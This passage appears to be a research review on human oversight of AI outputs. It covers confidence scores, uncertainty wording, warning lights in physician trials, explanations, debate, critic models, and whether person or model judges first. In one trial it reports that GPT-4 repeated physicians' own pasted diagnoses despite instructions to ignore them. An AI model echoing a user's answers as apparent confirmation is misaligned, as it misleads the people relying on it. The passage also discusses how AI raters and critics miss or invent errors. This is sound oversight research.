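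However, showing the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues think this is because people and the model found the same cases difficult. When the model was confident, people seldom disagreed with it, so trusting it more changed few decisions. When it was unsure, people could rely on their own judgement, but they were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. Half of the participants also knew that they had one fact the model lacked, the person's marital status. Knowing this did not significantly change how often they chose the model's answer.

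The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. But the result agrees with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which displayed confidence had no significant effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scores could help more when the person has knowledge that complements the model's. The call workers in Allegheny County would be closer to that situation, because they had heard the calls and could open the original records.

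Explanations did not work as a substitute for confidence scores. In a follow-up experiment, nine more people saw a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. They switched to the model's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low, even though Zhang and colleagues had hoped that the charts for uncertain predictions would look inconclusive and make people more cautious.

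### What people infer from the wording

Readers usually can't see a language model's internal probabilities, so they have to judge its confidence from its prose. To measure how well people do this, Steyvers and colleagues showed American adults questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o for trivia.

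People did little better than chance at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at judging which were right.

These figures also show how accurate the flags in the earlier warning-flag example had to be. The table estimates what each AUC would mean if 10% of right outputs were again flagged. It assumes that the estimates for right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width.

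| Basis for the flags | AUC | Errors flagged, out of 50 | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' impressions | 0.59–0.60 | 8–9 | 8–9% |
| The models' own probabilities | 0.75–0.78 | 18–21 | 16–18% |
| The detector in the example | 0.90 | 35 | 27% |

Flagging outputs at random would catch five of the 50 errors. Steyvers and colleagues used old models and chose their questions to spread the models' confidence evenly, so a current model on an ordinary mix of cases could do better or worse. A detector should be tested before anyone assumes it catches 70% of errors.

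In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their answers with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure". People thought an answer was less likely to be right when the phrase expressed more doubt. The researchers then simulated a system that matches its wording to its internal confidence by keeping only the trials in which the two matched. In those trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

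Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions still did not improve. They had learned when to doubt the model's answer, but didn't know enough to choose a better one. Across these experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

How often people rely on an answer depends greatly on the phrase that introduces it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers 4% of the time when they began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 84% with "I am sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Rates also differed between apparent synonyms, at 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so some of the differences may be chance. Even so, a developer who wants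 to convey 70% confidence in words would have to test which words do that.

Liao's overview of research on reliance, *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, also concludes that the way a system communicates uncertainty can greatly alter its effect. She cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and others, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, in which people answered medical questions with the help of a language model. When the model's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and were more accurate, mainly because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. The benefit depends on expressing doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong, since "I'm not sure" before a correct diagnosis would make people less likely to accept it.

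### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Liao sets out a simple model of reliance that shows when miscalibrated confidence does harm. Let *P*ₘ be the person's estimate of the probability that the model is right, and *P*ₕ their estimate of the probability that they would be right themselves. If a right decision brings a reward *R* and a wrong one a loss *L*, relying on the model is better when

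> *P*ₘ*R* − (1 − *P*ₘ)*L* > *P*ₕ*R* − (1 − *P*ₕ)*L*

The rewards and losses cancel out, leaving *P*ₘ > *P*ₕ. (They don't cancel if a missed tumour and a false alarm carry different losses.)

Suppose a radiologist knows she is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of scan. The software shows 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, so if she follows it, she loses 10 percentage points of accuracy. If the software were right 85% of the time, the 90% figure would still be too high, but it would do no harm because following the software would be the better choice. Miscalibration matters when the software's displayed confidence is above the person's accuracy and its true accuracy is below it, or the reverse. If models are most overconfident on hard tasks, as Moore found, these errors will tend to occur where a second opinion is most valuable.

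*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (Li and colleagues, 2024) found that miscalibrated confidence made people's decisions worse and that people had difficulty detecting it. Telling them how well calibrated the confidence was helped them detect the miscalibration, but they then relied on the poorly calibrated AI too little, so their decisions did not improve. A hospital that finds its software overconfident would do better to correct its confidence estimates than to add a warning about them.

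### A traffic light for physicians

In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors lowered trained physicians' diagnostic scores by 14 points. The same group's 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, reports how a warning signal affected 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

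Physicians in the control group saw only the recommendation. The others also saw two cues when they opened it. The first showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. The second rated that specific recommendation with a percentage and a red, orange or green light.

Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. According to the scoring rules published by Syfrah (2026), a site that lists clinical trials, the best choice of top diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable choice earned nine. Physicians also earned one point for each plausible alternative, each correct finding for or against a diagnosis, and each suitable next step.

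Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, *p* = 0.016), so the true benefit could be anywhere from negligible to large. The estimated gain on flawed recommendations also depends on which cases the average includes. It is 7.6 points if the average covers only the flawed cases, but about 15 points if it covers all six cases and the cues made no difference on the three sound ones.

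The trial's registry entry explains how the researchers planned to generate the lights. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1, each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The average of the three ratings set the colour:

| Light | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests |
| Orange | At or above that accuracy, but below 100% |
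| Green | 100% |

Using three models reduces the influence of one badly calibrated model, but averaging can hide a justified low rating. Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 90%. If two models overlook an error and give 97% while the third gives 80%, the average is 91% and the light is orange. Green requires complete confidence from all three models, so many sound recommendations probably get orange too. The rule also compares the models' ratings with a measured accuracy, which makes sense only if the ratings are calibrated, and red will appear too rarely if the models are overconfident.

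The abstract and registry entry don't report which colour each planted error received, so we can't tell from them how accurate the detector was. A similar detector would probably do worse in a hospital, where it would have to catch ChatGPT's natural errors. People wrote the study's errors on purpose, and a language model may easily recognise a mistake that it would not have made. But GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters, and if it has learned something false, it may well approve the same mistake when another copy makes it. The other two models may share some of its mistakes because they learned from similar text.

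Half of the recommendations were also wrong, which makes any detector look more trustworthy. At that error rate, 88% of the flags from the detector that catches 70% of errors and flags 10% of correct outputs would be right, compared with 27% when one output in 20 is wrong. Physicians in the trial had more reason to take a red light seriously than they would at work, and less chance to tire of false ones.

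General suspicion also helps more when the error rate is high, because there are fewer correct outputs to wrongly reject. Cues that simply made physicians more sceptical could therefore have raised scores in the trial and lowered them in practice.

The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues, because the physicians who saw them always saw both. Earlier research gives little reason to attribute the benefit to the general accuracy figure. Liao describes an experiment in which such a figure influenced how much people relied on a model overall, but less so once they had seen how it performed. In another experiment, such a figure did not help people tell right outputs from wrong ones. The light is the more likely cause, but only a trial with a separate group for each cue could confirm this.

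Before using such a light, a hospital could have the three models rate a few hundred past recommendations, including some that ChatGPT got wrong on its own, and count how many of the wrong recommendations and how many of the right ones turn the light red.

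## Giving people the means to check an output

A red light beside a recommendation gives a physician a reason to check it but doesn't help them find the mistake. Developers often add an explanation to help with this, such as a picture, a list of reasons or a paragraph of text. Some explanations, however, only make an output more convincing without making it easier to check.

### Justifying an answer and letting someone verify it

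*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Its main example is software that solves a maze. If the software reports only that a path exists, a person has to solve the maze herself or take the answer on trust. If it also draws the path, she can follow the line and check whether it crosses a wall.

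A heat map on a medical scan, by contrast, colours the regions that most affected the model's output. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over a shadow learns that the shadow influenced the model, but she still has to decide whether it is a tumour. The map can expose a gross mistake, for example if the bright patch in a search for lung cancer lies outside the lung. But Fok and Weld point out that models often make mistakes for plausible reasons, and that a model can be right even when its explanation looks wrong. Heat maps also may not describe the model well. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, warns that some kinds change substantially after small changes to the image, and that others highlight broad areas instead of precise structures.

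A technique such as highlighting can let people verify an output in one task but not in another. Suppose software answers "Ulm" when asked where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. But if software calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in its opening lines, the reader has to read the rest to confirm this, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

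If a drawn path crosses a wall, a person can tell that this route fails, but not whether the maze has another one. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect one drawn path to be little help, because the person needs to see the shortest path to each exit. Diagnosis is often like this second question, since a paragraph on why a rash fits psoriasis doesn't rule out ringworm, which may fit just as well.

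Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the AI's explanations let people verify its answer. They judged that five did, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three people did as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The close fit with the theory may partly reflect how Fok and Weld sorted the tasks, since they did it themselves and could see the results.

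Verification also only separates right outputs from wrong ones, so it helps little when the AI is rarely right. In one of their examples, an AI is right 10% of the time and two people can always tell when it is. The one who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82% with the AI, and the one who is 50% accurate reaches 55%. Some outputs can't be verified at all when the decision is due. Nobody can confirm a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, for example, because the outcome depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

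### When a check is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice. A person can accept the output, check it, or solve the problem alone, and weighs the effort each option takes against the value of a right answer.

A simplified version shows when checking wins. Let *q* be the probability that the output is wrong, *k* the cost of a check, *s* the cost of solving the problem from scratch and *L* the cost of letting an error through. Assume that the check always exposes an error and that solving the problem always gives the right answer. The expected costs are then

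> accept: *qL*
>
> check, and solve only if the output is wrong: *k* + *qs*
>
> solve: *s*

Checking is the cheapest of these if *k* is less than both (1 − *q*)*s* and *q*(*L* − *s*).

Suppose solving a case takes ten minutes and the person would spend an hour to avoid an error. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, a check is worthwhile if it takes less than eight minutes. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, the check has to take less than one minute. Checks therefore have to get much quicker as models improve, or people will reasonably stop checking.

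Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

The drawn path reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, but not noticeably on small and medium ones. In an exploratory analysis, accuracy on the largest mazes rose too. Solving those mazes alone took a lot of work, so the path saved much more effort. When the researchers replaced the path with written directions ("left, left, up, right"), people followed wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. The directions contained the same information, but people had to trace every step by hand to check them.

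A larger reward also made people more careful. They over-relied less when a correct maze earned them $0.50 than when it earned $0.01.

In another version, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. That result is hard to transfer to other work, because software that can mark the exact step where an answer goes wrong could usually withhold the answer. Mazes are also unusually easy to check, while a diagnosis or a legal argument may have no equivalent of the line for people to follow.

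### Explanations that didn't expose errors

An explanation that doesn't make an output easier to check may still make it more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people an AI that was about as accurate as they were, so that following it blindly would gain them little. Of the 1,626 participants, some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone with the AI saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or sentences for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

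People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone in all three tasks, but adding explanations didn't improve their accuracy further. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words as an explanation. Explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

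Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people found these cases easy on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI make obvious mistakes taught them to rely on it less.

Some participants saw better explanations, in which a researcher had chosen the highlighted passages by hand, but accuracy still did not improve significantly. Even so, 70% of these participants found the AI's help useful on beer reviews, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

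Using a simple model that people can fully understand, instead of adding an explanation afterwards, does not necessarily help them catch its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this with models that estimated the prices of New York apartments. Some participants saw the model's whole calculation, and others saw only its estimate. Those who saw a simple calculation were better at predicting what the model would estimate, but no better at deciding when to follow it. They were worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them from how odd the apartment was. According to figures that Bansal and colleagues compiled, people working alone missed the true price by an average of $331,000, people with the model by $232,000 and the model alone by $200,000.

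Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested heat maps on clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). They showed 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some of the AI predictions came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in very old patients. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays. For the biased model, these highlighted regions irrelevant to the disease, so an attentive clinician could have noticed a problem.

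| AI predictions shown | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps gave clinicians little or no protection in this experiment, though they did not make them more gullible. The difference of about two points between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Liao suggests that people overlook such signs because they may lack the motivation or knowledge to work through an explanation, and because it can distract them. The explanation then ends up serving as a justification of the output.

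Reviews of explanations in medicine can give a more favourable impression because many of the studies didn't measure whether explanations help people notice the AI's errors. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 24 of the 33 studies that looked at clinicians' trust reported a benefit, as did 23 of the 34 that looked at decisions. Only six looked at safety, and two of those found harm. Of the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, two showed explanations to the people using the AI, and none tested whether the explanations changed their decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, which is an improvement only if the diagnoses are accurate enough to justify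 it.

### Skin diagnosis by lay people and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026 under another title. Participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, a set of similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or a paragraph written by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. Everyone gave one answer with the AI's help and one without.

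In the first experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photos showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12 (83.3%). People were right 69.7% of the time without the AI and 75.8% with it. Nearly all of the gain came from photos of harmless moles.

| Shown with the AI's prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | … when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
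| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Every explanation moved people further towards the AI's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong, and the written explanation moved them furthest. When the AI was wrong, the written explanation did more harm than the prediction alone. That difference was statistically significant, although the overall differences between the four formats were not.

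If these effects stayed the same with other models, lay people would do better with the written explanation than with the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. So with a good model, persuasion raises average accuracy. But it doesn't help anyone find the errors, and someone with a melanoma who is persuaded not to see a doctor may be seriously harmed.

Three dermatologists rated the explanations. When the AI was right, poor written explanations persuaded lay people more than poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images did. The written explanations rarely invented features. Their weakness was applying the usual warning signs of melanoma to ambiguous features. For one harmless mole that the AI had called melanoma, the text said "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay reader could confirm this from the photo but would not know that harmless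 moles can be lopsided too, and so could not judge whether it supported the diagnosis.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, typing as many as three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images. The main results cover the ten images that showed one of four diseases, and the AI was right on eight of them. Physicians put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% of the time with it. The AI's wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them.

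In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article for MIT, Zewe reports that the physicians did best with a bare prediction, which raised their accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points with the written explanation. But the difference was not statistically significant, as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) points out. The confidence interval runs from a 21-point disadvantage for the written explanation to a four-point advantage. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, physicians did best with a model's step-by-step reasoning, so it would be premature to remove written explanations for all clinicians.

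The resistance of Xu's physicians to wrong advice is hard to interpret because they were so rarely right alone that there were few correct answers for it to change to wrong ones. Jabbour's clinicians started at 73% accuracy and lost 11 points with a biased model. Xu's physicians also made limited use of good advice. They would have been right on 80% of the images of the four diseases if they had always put the AI's prediction first.

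Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Because both groups did the same task, this is better evidence that expertise matters. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu explains that an expert can evaluate an explanation against existing knowledge, while someone with less experience may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

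The study's measure of deference is less convincing. It counts people as "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of missing both of two cases that the AI got wrong, and so could easily be counted as deferential. The finding that deferential people were less accurate without AI therefore partly follows from the definition.

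The written explanations did clearly help physicians in one respect, judging when their own diagnoses were likely to be right. Without AI, the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was only 0.08. With written explanations, it was 0.49, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. A physician who knows which of her diagnoses are doubtful can order a test or ask a colleague, though participants in the experiment could do neither. They also had no medical history to go on, and the researchers acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

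### Sources for a long answer

A language model may write a paragraph with a few claims about a picture of a mole, but it may also write several pages with dozens of claims, and the reader then has to decide which to check. Cited sources can make checking easier if each claim links to the passage that supports it, but a link to a 200-page guideline saves little effort. The reader still has to confirm that the source exists, supports the claim, and applies to the case at hand.

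Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared sources with explanations in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. Eighty online workers judged whether factual claims were true. Some saw relevant Wikipedia passages, and others saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. Both kinds of help raised accuracy from about 59% to a little under 75%, and reading ChatGPT's explanation took less than half as long as reading the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people were right only about a third of the time, less often than people who had no help. Showing the passages and the explanation together was no better than showing the passages alone.

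People worked faster with the explanations because they didn't have to read the evidence, but they needed to read it to notice a mistake. An institution that measured only speed and average accuracy would prefer the explanations.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people deal with hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements from language models. They found that showing people sources and inconsistencies, which makes checking easier, helps more reliably than general warnings. In one experiment they describe, the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, warnings made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false statements.

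Blanchard and colleagues separate doubting a statement, checking it and relying on it, since a person can do any of these without the others. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. When people accept a false statement, most of this research can't show whether they never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. Each of these failures would need a different remedy, and logs of which sources people open would help to distinguish them.

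People can miss an error even when the correct information is easy to find. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the review cites, the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The tribunal held the airline responsible. Courts have also sanctioned lawyers who filed documents with invented citations, reasoning that checking them was the lawyers' job.

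### Arguments on both sides

Another approach is to show the case against an answer as well as the case for it. Bansal and colleagues tried this by explaining the AI's two leading answers. In their pilot study, explaining both answers made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations than explaining only the top one, but it also helped less when the AI was right. They then built a version that explained the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but final accuracy did not improve significantly. Some people may have correctly doubted the AI but failed to find the right answer themselves.

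Si and colleagues got a similar result. People who saw one ChatGPT explanation of why a claim was true and another of why it was false were less likely to be misled than people who saw only a wrong explanation. Overall, they still did no better than people who read the Wikipedia passages.

Two-sided arguments worked better when they contained something people could trust without checking it themselves. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a language model argue for different answers to a question about a long story. The human judges couldn't read the story, but software confirmed which of the debaters' quotations came from it. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no arguments. Each debater also had a reason to point out what the other had left out.

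The setting was favourable, because one of the two answers was always right and readers could settle the question by checking the text. A physician may face two well-argued diagnoses that are both wrong, with no document to check them against.

### Criticism from a second model

A second model can also look for mistakes in the first model's output and describe them. A specific criticism is often easy to check. For example, a reader can check the claim "The dose in line 12 is ten times the dose in the patient's chart" by comparing two numbers.

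In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. They used both mistakes that people had inserted into ChatGPT's code and mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself. The critic caught more bugs than code reviewers paid by OpenAI. For ChatGPT's own mistakes, evaluators preferred the critic's criticisms to those written by people 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless.

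The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to change correct code. Reviewers who worked with it reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone and caught about as many real ones, so they contributed mainly by rejecting false criticisms. This division of labour suits code because a programmer can run the code to check whether a reported bug is real.

In the experiment Illingworth describes, when the AI assistant was wrong, people judging AI outputs caught fewer errors with it than without it. An assistant can wrongly reassure people by missing a mistake, or mislead them by criticizing something that is correct.

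A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the reader checking each criticism. Suppose an analyst receives 30 machine-written summaries a day, each with 20 statements, and 30 of the 600 statements are wrong. Checking all 600 at a minute each would take ten hours. A critic raises 60 objections, of which 21 identify real errors and 39 are mistaken.

| What the analyst does | Time | Wrong statements left |
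|---|---|---|
| Accepts the summaries as they are | None | 30 |
| Checks every objection, and corrects the real errors | 1 hour | 9 |
| Accepts every objection without checking | Almost none | 48 |

The last row assumes that the analyst replaces each of the 39 correct statements with a wrong one. So with the same critic, she can end up with fewer than a third of the original errors or with more errors than she started with.

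The analyst can spare the hour only at this volume. If the organisation starts producing 300 summaries a day, checking the objections alone takes ten hours, and the analyst will have to skip some or accept them unread. Making each check quicker delays this problem, but a model can increase its output much faster than an organisation can hire people to read it.

Criticism may be most useful for finding omissions, which citations can't reveal because they support only what the model wrote. If a second model with access to the original documents flags a report as missing from a summary, the analyst can open that report and judge whether it matters.

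## Deciding who judges first and which cases go to whom

An analyst who can't check everything a model produces can leave some cases to the model, or change when she sees its output. Much software shows the model's answer as soon as someone opens a case.

| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | Human time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model first:** the person sees its answer along with the case | The person's oversights | One reading | The answer influences the person's judgement, so the model's errors get through |
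| **Person first:** the person decides, then sees the model's answer and may revise | The person's oversights, and model errors that conflict with the first judgement | One reading, plus a look at the disagreements | People stick to their first answer and waste good advice |
| **Model on request** | The person's errors on cases where they feel unsure | One reading, plus any consultation | People who are confidently wrong don't ask |
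| **Two independent readings,** with a third to settle disagreements | Errors that only one of the two makes | Two readings (one if the model is a reader), plus the third | Nobody examines the errors that both make |
| **Splitting the cases** between person and model | Model errors on the cases sent to the person | None for the model's share | Nobody sees the model's errors on its own share |

### Making people commit, ask or wait

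A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement to make someone think, such as a checklist before surgery. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer with an explanation, and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, while others first had to give their own answer, click a button, or wait 30 seconds.

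| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Commit, ask or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the correction rate, but people with no AI still did much better on the same meals. The three steps did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show which is best.

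Overall accuracy was about the same with and without the forcing steps. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% for people in the forcing groups. That difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, the forcing steps would lower accuracy with an AI that was right 95% of the time, because the few extra errors people caught would not make up for the good suggestions they rejected.

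Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the evidence is mixed. People found the forcing designs more complex but were not significantly less willing to use them. The researchers also found that people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when the AI was wrong, which might only mean that people who trust an AI follow it.

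The benefit also varied with how much people enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Among people high in this trait, forcing raised the share who got both the ingredient and the substitute right when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups gained about equally on the easier measure, picking the right ingredient. A hospital that introduces such a step should check whether it helps all its staff or mainly those who already enjoy thinking hard.

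### Radiologists who seldom changed their answers

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the first two arrangements in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's findings along with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the AI's and could revise their answers.

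Anchoring was stronger when the AI's findings came first. When the AI reported a finding, 71% of the model-first radiologists' answers agreed, compared with 65% in the person-first group. The difference came almost entirely from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. On findings that experts usually agree about, the effect on accuracy depended on whether the AI was right:

| | Model first | Person first |
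|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The display itself seems to have influenced the radiologists. A red triangle appeared beside any finding to which the AI gave at least 60% confidence. Model-first radiologists reported 48% of the findings just above this threshold and 20% of those just below it, while the person-first group reported 40% and 25%. The person-first group rarely revised its answers, so its gap probably reflects real differences between the images. The larger gap in the model-first group suggests that the triangle swayed those radiologists.

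Person-first radiologists revised too few of their answers. They changed 70 of 10,560, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. A finding is either present or absent, so one side is right in any disagreement. The AI was 94% accurate, the radiologists were 90% accurate after revisions, and the two agreed on 89% of findings, so the AI was right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements. Answering first protected these radiologists from some of the AI's errors, but they gained almost nothing from its correct answers.

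Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's advice took about as long as those who saw it first, averaging 191 seconds per image compared with 189, though individuals varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. Those who decided first found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. A rule that sends serious disagreements to a colleague might recover some of the AI advice they ignored.

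### A language model as first or second opinion

Physicians changed their answers more readily in the trial by Everett and colleagues. They scored 85% when GPT-4 gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second. After seeing GPT-4's second opinion, physicians improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. They may have been more willing to change their answers because the system criticised their diagnoses as well as its own, instead of just displaying an answer.

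The trial did not establish which order is better. The difference in overall scores was 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, which matter most to the patient, the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (*p* = 0.026). These scores don't show which order led participants to miss more of the model's errors.

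Having the model judge first was also slightly quicker, at 631 seconds per case compared with 688. That difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

The trial also revealed a problem that older diagnostic software doesn't have. In the second-opinion group, physicians pasted their own answers into the conversation along with the case, and the model tended to repeat those answers even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the conversation contained them, and in 3% when it did not. A physician may therefore take the model's agreement as confirmation when the model is partly repeating the physician's own answers.

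Software can avoid this by running the model on the case alone, storing its answer, and showing it only after the physician has committed to their own. The two judgements are then independent, and the model can compare them afterwards.

### Two independent readings

Breast-cancer screening in much of Europe already relies on independent judgements. Eisemann and colleagues describe the German system, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a consensus conference or an arbiter may settle the result.

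The benefit of double reading depends on how different the readers' errors are. Suppose two readers each miss 20% of tumours and recall 5% of healthy women, and a third reader of the same ability settles disagreements. If their errors are independent, the first two both miss 4% of tumours and the third wrongly dismisses another 6.4%, so the process misses about 10%. It recalls only 0.7% of healthy women and takes about 2.1 readings per woman on average. But if the first two readers always miss the same tumours, the third never sees those cases, and the process still misses 20%.

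A model can replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, which saves nearly half the work. It may also make different errors from a second radiologist, whose training is similar to the first's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD could not see the AI's results. Any mammogram with an AI score above a set threshold went to a consensus conference, even if the radiologists had seen nothing wrong. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), while the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04).

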